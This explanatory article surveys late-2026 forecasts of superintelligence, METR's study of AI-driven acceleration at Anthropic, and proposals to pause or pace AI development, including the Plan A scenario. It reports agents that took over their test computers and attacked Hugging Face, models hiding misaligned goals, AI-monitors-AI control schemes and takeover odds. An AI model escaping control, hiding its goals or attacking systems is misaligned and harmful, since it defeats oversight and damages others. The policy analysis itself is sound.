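# How expected dates for superintelligence shape views on pausing and coordinating AI development

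## What AI timelines are, where they stand, and what a pause would mean

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. The level that matters most in policy debates is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody has built such a system. At the end of 2026, some forecasters think superintelligence may arrive within a year or two, others expect it in the 2040s or later, and some allow that it may not arrive this century.

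People use these estimates to argue about whether AI companies should pause their work, slow it down, speed it up or accept international limits, but the date alone does not determine someone's position. Two people can both expect superintelligence by 2030, and one can conclude that all development has to stop while the other concludes that their own country or company must get there first. People who expect it after 2040 also disagree. Some of the confusion arises because people give dates for different events and use "pause" for measures that have little in common.

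### Timelines as probability distributions

A forecaster who says "2030" usually means that 2030 is their median, the year by which they think superintelligence is 50% likely to have arrived. Their full forecast is a probability distribution, which gives a chance of arrival for each year from the near future to decades away.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for wide probability distributions and examines the one Daniel Kokotajlo published before his latest update. Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and is among the best-known advocates of short timelines. He was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His curve peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on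 either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also divided the probability by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. A minister who heard only the median and planned for 2029 to 2031 would have badly misread the forecast.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, makes the point more exactly. Take two forecasters at the end of 2026. One has a median at the end of 2030 and the other at the end of 2040, so their median waits are 4 and 14 years. Give both a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This produces an early hump and a long tail to the right, much like the curves that real forecasters draw. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then

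P(arrival within *t*) = Φ( ln(*t*/*m*) / σ )

where *m* is the median wait, σ (the log standard deviation) sets how wide the curve is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the later forecaster, with σ = 0.8, the end of 2030 gives ln(4/14) = −1.25. Dividing by 0.8 gives −1.57, and Φ(−1.57) is about 0.06.

| Illustrative forecaster | Arrival by end of 2030 | Arrival by end of 2035 | 80% interval |
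|---|---|---|---|
| Median 2030, σ = 0.8 | 50% | about 85% | mid-2028 to early 2038 |
| Median 2040, σ = 0.8 | about 6% | about 29% | start of 2032 to start of 2066 |
| Median 2040, σ = 1.2 | about 15% | about 36% | start of 2030 to early 2092 |

The people in the bottom two rows both have a median of 2040, but one thinks arrival within four years is two and a half times as likely as the other does. For anyone deciding what to do before 2030, that difference matters more than the shared median.

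Several different dates can also accurately summarize a single probability distribution. The distribution with a median at the end of 2030 peaks in early 2029 and has a mean in mid-2032. Two people who share this forecast would appear to disagree by more than three years if one quoted the peak and the other quoted the mean.

### Milestones and current forecasts

A timeline also has to specify an event. The oldest of the usual ones is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though almost every forecaster defines it somewhat differently. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by dating narrower milestones. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) dated an "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI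 for software. By November the group was mostly forecasting more advanced AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as AI good enough that a company would prefer a staff of automated researchers and no humans to a staff of the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

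TED-AI is at the threshold of superintelligence as defined above. An SAR falls short of it, since a system could run an AI laboratory and still be a poor litigator. People forecast when an SAR will arrive because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, expects an SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI for this reason, and he sometimes counts the SAR itself as a form of superintelligence. He also lists other events people mean when they talk about timelines, including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before or after any of the technical milestones.

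Other forecasters set different bars:

- The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel of experts, and a group of people with strong forecasting records, about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from its users, runs one question on "weakly general AI" and a harder one on the "first general AI system". For the harder one the system must also show robotic skill, by assembling a model car.
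- Katja Grace and colleagues, in the AI Impacts survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers in 2023 when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

As of December 2026 the forecasts stand as follows.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
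| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz (thezvi), late 2026 | SAR | somewhat under 50% in 2027; something close to it expected by end of 2028 | the 2028 expectation assumes no slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | none |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | none |
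| Ord (Forethought), 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific progress | median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | none stated |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | median 2047 | no major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, as its panel defines it | median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

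The 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because they refer to different machines, so a person can accept both without contradiction. The 2027 date is for a machine that replaces the research staff of an AI company, while the 2050 date is for one that beats a strong professional in every desk job.

Different conditions widen the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and its panel's median estimate is an 80% chance that most panelists will agree this has happened. If one person held both the conditional median of 2050 and the 80% estimate, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Their unconditional median would therefore be some time after 2050.

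The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, instead of every *task* as in the main question, the median answer moved from 2047 to 2116. Respondents who believed both answers would have to think that machines could do all the tasks almost seventy years before they could do all the jobs, which is implausible. Many of them probably had no settled view, so a precise-looking survey median deserves less trust.

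But differing definitions don't explain the whole gap. TED-AI would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold or come very close, and Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. A forecaster who accepts an SAR in 2027 but still expects AGI in 2050 has to believe in a very slow takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. Automated researchers would have to take two decades to automate the rest of office work. That view is coherent, but it needs a separate argument.

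The forecasts also differ in age. The longest ones in the table date from 2023 and from the spring of 2026, and the shortest from after 5 November 2026, when a study appeared that Lifland and colleagues call the single biggest source of their change of mind. (A few months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on an SAR before 2029.)

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, four of its researchers examined whether progress at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had sped up and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. They reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in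 October 2026* (2026).

METR's central estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR calls this very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The main statistical evidence is an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmark scores, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the last twelve months as in the two years before October 2025.

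The researchers guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration came from AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model, did not explain it. Anthropic's staff mostly use the models as assistants, and METR saw only early signs of AI making important contributions on its own. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight because employees answered hastily and one person's speed at a task is a poor guide to a company's speed.

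Lifland and colleagues turned METR's numbers into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is consistent with four fifths of the extra 0.9 being about 0.7. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs experiments and computers to run them on, and these don't increase in proportion when staff work faster. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their own forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

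How much the figure shortens a forecast depends on where in METR's range the true value lies. If the new rate holds steady, a milestone that was four years away at the old rate would be about three years away at 1.3 times that rate, two years away at twice the rate, and sixteen months away at three times the rate. Very short forecasts assume that the rate keeps rising, because better models speed up the work on the next ones. Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes this assumption explicit in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

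Much therefore depends on whether something will stop the compounding. METR reported no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. But it said that it had no confidence in this conclusion, and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

The study also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra summarises it, overall progress must be, or be about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk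 Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

One good reason for doubt is the redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, and METR writes that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder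 to check, and agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and noted critics' worry that METR can hardly act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it does rely on them for access to their models.

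METR itself raised two technical problems with its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on the rest of research. The comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio even if current progress were unremarkable. METR also notes that its estimate could be too low if automation spreads to more of the research process.

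The speed-up also shows clearly only in unreleased models. Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on thezvi, that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace changed just once, in a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. The technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times, which rose to 1.9 once METR added the unreleased models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's follow-up of 20 November, does use public models. It too reports that the skills that matter for AI research are improving rapidly, and that this improvement is getting harder to measure.

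In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the work tasks AI can complete are far shorter than benchmark trends imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than popular extrapolations, and the gap is widening. Naam uses little if any Anthropic data, because the company has not released any of similar quality, so he has not shown that METR is wrong about Anthropic. But if he is right about OpenAI and Google, the length of well-specified tasks that AI can complete could double while AI improves much less at the messy parts of research, which an SAR also has to do.

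The evidence supports a real acceleration at one company, probably caused mainly by AI. It supports any particular date much less strongly, because the dates depend on the compounding, and METR trusts the evidence on that least.

### Pause, pacing and halt

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project conclude from their new forecast that it is urgent to pause or substantially "pace" frontier AI development, ideally with an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. This recommendation includes three different measures that people in the debate often treat as one.

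A *pause* is a temporary stop to work that makes frontier AI, the most advanced systems, more capable. Existing systems stay in use, and safety research could continue. One company can pause alone or the whole industry can pause together, either until a set date or until a condition is met. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, wants a pause that lasts until alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and security are much better, as thezvi reports. Meeting a condition like that could take months or many years.

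*Pacing* means that AI companies deliberately improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without stopping. The word comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in September 2026 urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Scripps News reported. Pacing can last for as long as companies keep to it.

A *halt* is an internationally enforced stop with no fixed end date. It binds every country that could build frontier AI, including those that would rather continue building it. It therefore needs inspection and some penalty for cheating, whereas a pause can rest on a promise among a few companies.

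Pausing, pacing and halting affect a timeline very differently. Suppose again that superintelligence is four years away at the present speed. If everyone at the frontier pauses for one year, then resumes where they left off, it is five years away. If everyone paces development at half speed, it is eight years away. Under a halt, there is no date until governments lift it. These figures are upper limits in practice. Chip makers may keep building during a pause, so that work resumes at a faster rate than before. If only the leading company pauses, superintelligence is delayed at most until its nearest rival would build it.

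The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown." This condition matters because a government deciding whether to act needs to know what to expect if nobody does. Many other forecasts have no such condition. Some forecasters may say 2040 because they think the technology is hard, and others because they expect governments to step in well before then. Citing the second group's 2040 as a reason not to step in is circular, because that date already assumes governments will.

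## The case for pausing because superintelligence is near

It takes several more claims to get from the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 to its conclusion that an industry-wide pause, and then an international agreement, is urgent. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. At the present pace, superintelligence will arrive within a few years.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and a failure could be impossible to undo.
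3. Working this out will take many years, more than the present pace leaves.
4. No company, regulator or government can supply those years while development carries on.

Developers therefore have to stop, or slow down a great deal, and soon.

Only the claim about when superintelligence will arrive is a forecast. The claim about alignment describes today's techniques and would be just as true if superintelligence were due in 2060. How long the remaining work will take matters only in comparison with the arrival date. The claim about institutions depends on the date indirectly, since governments can build institutions in fourteen years that they can't build in two.

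The argument for pausing because superintelligence is near requires that the remaining alignment work take longer than the time left before superintelligence arrives. Any delay has to last at least as long as the difference. If alignment needs 10 more years of work, someone who expects superintelligence in four years is six years short, while someone who expects it in 14 has four years to spare. If it needs 25 more years, both are short, by 21 and 11 years. A guess about how long alignment will take can therefore matter as much as a guess about when superintelligence will arrive, and people have much less data to base it on.

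In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explained why he thinks *N* is large. An AI that has the wrong goals and understands its situation may hide those goals until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on finding and patching each fault. He also expects methods to change several times before superintelligence, and thinks developers will sometimes have to stop and redo a training run. Safety measures take time too. He is confident that a few months won't be enough ("Most things take more than three months"), thinks a year probably won't be either, and isn't sure about a decade. His arguments are good reasons to expect delays, but they don't give a specific value for *N*.

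### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano wants a pause even more urgently, for a somewhat different reason. He runs the Alignment Research Center, co-invented a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, and was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released on 16 November, Christiano estimates that if nobody slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He argues that AI companies should pause work on better ways to build and train models (algorithmic progress) until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

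He cares so much about security because it determines whether anyone can slow down later. Suppose a company is halfway through an intelligence explosion, the runaway speed-up that recursive self-improvement might cause, and sees its models going wrong. If China can steal the weights, stopping the company's own work will no longer stop the process. In extracts that thezvi (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he worries that slowing down at that stage would be "very costly and painful". He also doubts that companies and governments would notice the trouble in time.

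Christiano therefore wants to slow down now partly so that slowing down later remains possible. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three public lectures he gave in Toronto earlier that month, in which he made the same case. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Multiplying that by the 1 in 3 gives about a 1 in 6 chance that a superintelligence will be built in the next year and take over. This is a rough estimate, because he did not give the 50% figure for that year specifically.

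He supports his short timeline with an analogy to mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told the audience that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and that a shortage of computing power holds it back more. That shortage is a serious limit, since a researcher can often check a proof with little computing power but has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is more direct evidence, though by itself it is far from enough to justify a 1 in 3 chance.

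He also points to the incident in July when OpenAI's agents took over the computers running a test of them and attacked the company Hugging Face. In his view, the agents did most of what a takeover attempt would involve, but they did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, so the incident is better evidence that developers can lose control of their systems for a few days than that the systems would try to keep control.

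### AI 2040: Plan A

Christiano sets a condition for ending his pause. The AI Futures Project describes a much longer delay in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China put off superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios, which saw the essay before its release, summed up the aim in *First look* (2026) as slowing superintelligence so that the world is ready when it comes. Ryuta Hamamoto, of the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, gives a detailed second-hand account of the scenario and its supplements in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), which he wrote with the help of AI and corrected against the original in October.

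In the scenario without a deal, superintelligence arrives around 2030. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, gave roughly even odds to progress at least this fast when the writing began, and Kokotajlo expects somewhat faster progress. In early 2030, an Automated Coder makes AI software research five times as fast as in 2026. An SAR raises this to 25 times by the middle of the year, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI raises it to 250 times by the end. At 25 times, one month of research yields about two years of progress at the 2026 rate, and at 250 times, about two decades. Superintelligence itself appears in early 2031, so the 2030 date refers to the runaway acceleration that leads to it.

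In Plan A, a new US president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing but speaks only for himself, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China's leaders have similar fears about runaway AI and are also losing the race, so an enforced tie suits them. Chip makers and owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million, report first. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.

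During that year everyone stops training new models. People keep using the existing ones, and inspectors install devices in the data centres to check that no one is training new ones. Most other countries then join what becomes the Consortium.

Research starts again in 2030. The United States and China set a ceiling on how capable AI can be and raise it together. Existing companies still train and sell models, but they have to make almost all of their research public. This lets rivals catch up and makes it harder for a company to build a hidden loyalty into a model. The Consortium prefers progress to come from bigger data centres rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread.

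If the agreement collapsed, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, countries would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before, and would go even faster than if they had never stopped. Under a proposed remedy called "mutually assured compute destruction", China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each side would move to seize the other's data centres, and the owners would destroy them first.

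In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium pauses again. AIs do most of the alignment research over the next five years, although nobody yet has good grounds to trust them. The AIs work inside guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. The researchers first try to get AIs that will do alignment work honestly, then have those AIs tackle the whole problem. In 2040 regulators are satisfied enough to loosen the limits, and a careful approach to superintelligence begins. If alignment were still unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

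Plan A therefore consists of a pause of about a year, five years of pacing, and another pause of five years, rather than a single ten-year pause. AI becomes far more capable during the five years of pacing.

### If there is no deal

The scenario's four other endings are Plans B, C, D and S. Under Plan B, "Sabotage", the United States merges its leading laboratories into one project under the president and attacks China's AI programme to widen the American lead. It then uses the lead to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading laboratory gives up some of its existing lead for safety work, and a stronger version, C+, adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, and Plan S is a halt.

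Lifland compared the plans in a supplement. The table shows his median estimates, which assume that each plan begins in early 2029. It also shows the range of odds that five of the authors gave to each plan happening, as Hamamoto reports them.

| Plan | Time from Automated Coder to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds of the plan happening |
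|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | about 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leader spends its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, and his co-authors' estimates differ considerably. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover in the race at 10%, and Ryan Greenblatt puts it at 55%.

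The estimates suggest that the authors value more than extra time. Plans C and D take almost equally long, yet Lifland thinks C is much safer, presumably because developers put more of their effort into safety under C. Physical sabotage gains twice as much time as domestic regulation but raises the chance of avoiding takeover by only five percentage points.

That makes Plan B a poor fallback. The authors say they have "complicated feelings" about it. They think it carries a high risk of war, and that a government could easily carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown. By 2031 in the scenario, advisers are pressing the president to choose between handing control to AIs and escalating towards war.

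Since July the group has moved towards having the United States act first. Kokotajlo now thinks the country should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. If China never accepted, the result would look like C+.

The authors have more sympathy for Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. They don't recommend it because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so. By then, researchers would have made less progress on safety than under Plan A, because they wouldn't have had better AI to work with.

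### Lost benefits, politics and control

Delaying superintelligence also delays whatever good it would do. Maxwell Tabarrok, whose comments appear in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, asked what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if development had paused in 2023. He argued that alignment has improved alongside capabilities because customers want products they can control. Larsen replied that Plan A recommends scaling quickly to expert-level AI and pausing only then. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Alexander claims that Plan A's slow world would outpace the fast one its opponents imagine, with triple-digit annual growth and a cure for cancer by 2035.

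The promise of early abundance works as a reply only if expert-level AI transforms the economy within a few years. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, seriously doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in a single year, as this one does for 2032. If he is right, people would still be waiting during the second pause for much of the abundance Alexander promises. Tabarrok's question about 2023 is weaker because alignment researchers in Plan A can study and work with AI at the level of top experts, which nobody had in 2023.

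Some people worry that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long collapse in funding and interest. The post calls never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace had argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are not going to forget about it. The worry about investment applies more to an immediate industry-wide pause than to Plan A, in which companies keep selling AI and building data centres.

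Even the authors doubt that governments will adopt their plan. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview with Rodriguez and Cox gives odds of 5–20%, slightly higher than the supplement's, but its estimate is for "Plan A (or something like it)". Kokotajlo also thinks it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the GreaterWrong website, questions whether China would see any need for an agreement. The United States leads in AI models by perhaps eight months, while China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Chinese leaders may well doubt that an eight-month lead could be decisive. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but said that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Even if the country that is falling behind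 always has a motive, both countries would have to want a deal at the same time.

The critic also points out that the scenario includes no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning while in use, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. A government about to let its rival cripple its economy would surely want firmer rules. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and that he would welcome a better design. He may be right, but the critic's complaint was that governments would refuse to sign such an agreement.

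Another concern is who would control all this machinery. Ramez Naam accepts that the plan is meant to limit government power, but calls its actual proposals "profoundly authoritarian". *Is it Actually a Deal?* calculates that the plan would allow at most the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide for AI use with a full guarantee that nobody keeps people's queries. The limit for computing power without that guarantee is 100 billion, a million times as much. If people did most of their thinking and business through AI, governments could read nearly all of it.

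Kokotajlo answers that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C or D, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He also says Plan A would still work with far more private use, but he accepts that governments could adopt the monitoring and drop the privacy rules. A commenter went further, arguing that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that concentrates it in the hands of whoever carries it out, and that they would have every reason to prefer the second. There is a fair case that Plan A is better than a race in this respect, but not that its protections would last.

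### Why ten years

The length of the delay is partly a choice, but Alexander sets an upper limit based on several dangers that grow with time. International agreements break down. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. According to the group's model, a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that he assumes inspectors would miss could become a decisive threat after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university might eventually own enough computing power to train a dangerous AI, and then inspections would stop working. He concludes that countries should get what they need from the agreement within a decade or two.

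Nobody has calculated a lower limit in the same way. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that they could do it in a few years with the help of a billion human-level AIs that were already aligned and thought 100 times as fast as people. Having aligned AIs to start with assumes that developers have already solved a good part of the problem. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects such collaborations between people and AIs to settle on wrong answers, and would prefer a halt.

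The choice of 2040 is also partly a storytelling decision. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the AIs in the scenario move on to superintelligence soon after the handover for "narrative flow", and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.

### If the default date were 2040

If the same group expected superintelligence in 2040 with no intervention, the world would reach Plan A's headline date without any agreement. The group would still object to going from automated research to superintelligence in about a year, since a takeoff that began in 2039 could be just as short. Kokotajlo's points about hidden failures and repeated training runs don't depend on when superintelligence arrives, and neither does the group's fear that a president or chief executive would use it to seize power. They would probably still want a deal, timed for shortly before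 the takeoff, as in the scenario.

Even someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 might want to set up inspections years before there is anything to pause. Inspections may get harder as chips become cheaper and algorithms more efficient, which would be a reason not to wait until 2039 to start tracking chips.

The case for pausing immediately is much weaker if superintelligence is expected in 2040. Christiano wants to stop algorithmic progress because companies can't protect systems that could exist within months. With fourteen years, companies could improve their security while continuing their work. The AI Futures Project's urgency in November also came from expecting an SAR in 2027.

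When Kokotajlo and his co-authors finished *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario, his median for AGI was 2028 and theirs ranged from 2031 to 2035. Several of them later signed Plan A together. This is a little evidence that people can agree on what to do even when their medians are three to seven years apart, though that gap is noticeably smaller than the one between 2030 and 2040.

Supporters are clearer about what would change their minds completely. Alexander says that if the world is merely heading for "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations in the 2040s", he is wrong about everything. Mowshowitz thinks Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050, and tells people who don't expect it soon to oppose the plan openly. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would side with the critics if he were sure that AI was a normal technology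 and lean towards the authors if he were sure of superintelligence in 2030, but he is sure of neither. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wished the authors had spent more time on what to do if recursive self-improvement stalls or slows.

These statements leave open whether a pause would be justified if superintelligence were certain to come, but not until 2040. The answer would depend mostly on how hard alignment is. Soares, for example, thinks that anything close to modern methods will fail. In his view, ten extra years would help only if researchers used them to find different methods, so he would have reason to want a halt whether superintelligence was due in 2040 or ten years earlier.

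## The case for slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks dangerous AI could be very near and that safety researchers need more time. But he opposes a pause. He wants AI companies to slow development, and he thinks one or two extra years could make a large difference. He is much more optimistic than Soares and believes developers can build AI safely if they take enough care.

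### What an extra year or two would buy

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that is just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Counting from September, that is between March and September 2027.

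Agents could do this without being superintelligent. Someone could accept Amodei's warning and still expect superintelligence in 2040. His case for slowing down therefore depends less on when superintelligence arrives than the AI Futures Project's case does, though it still depends on AI becoming dangerous soon.

Amodei also thinks delay has only recently become useful. When people called for a pause in 2023, he says, models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and developers can learn a lot from watching them go wrong. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers spent that time on alignment, he thinks they could greatly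 reduce the risk of a serious failure. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants people to use AI.

If Amodei is right, a year of delay is worth more when the models available for study resemble the dangerous ones. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040 might then prefer to wait until the late 2030s to slow down. But next year's models will always be better to study than this year's, so people could use the same argument to put off slowing down until it was too late. Amodei's position makes most sense if today's models are already worth studying but can't yet do catastrophic damage, and if that combination won't last.

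### Why he rejects a pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. The worry about authoritarian states counts against a pause that China doesn't join, while the lost benefits would count against even a worldwide pause. Those benefits matter to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

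His strategy for Anthropic also requires it to keep building. He wants a "race to the top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. For example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

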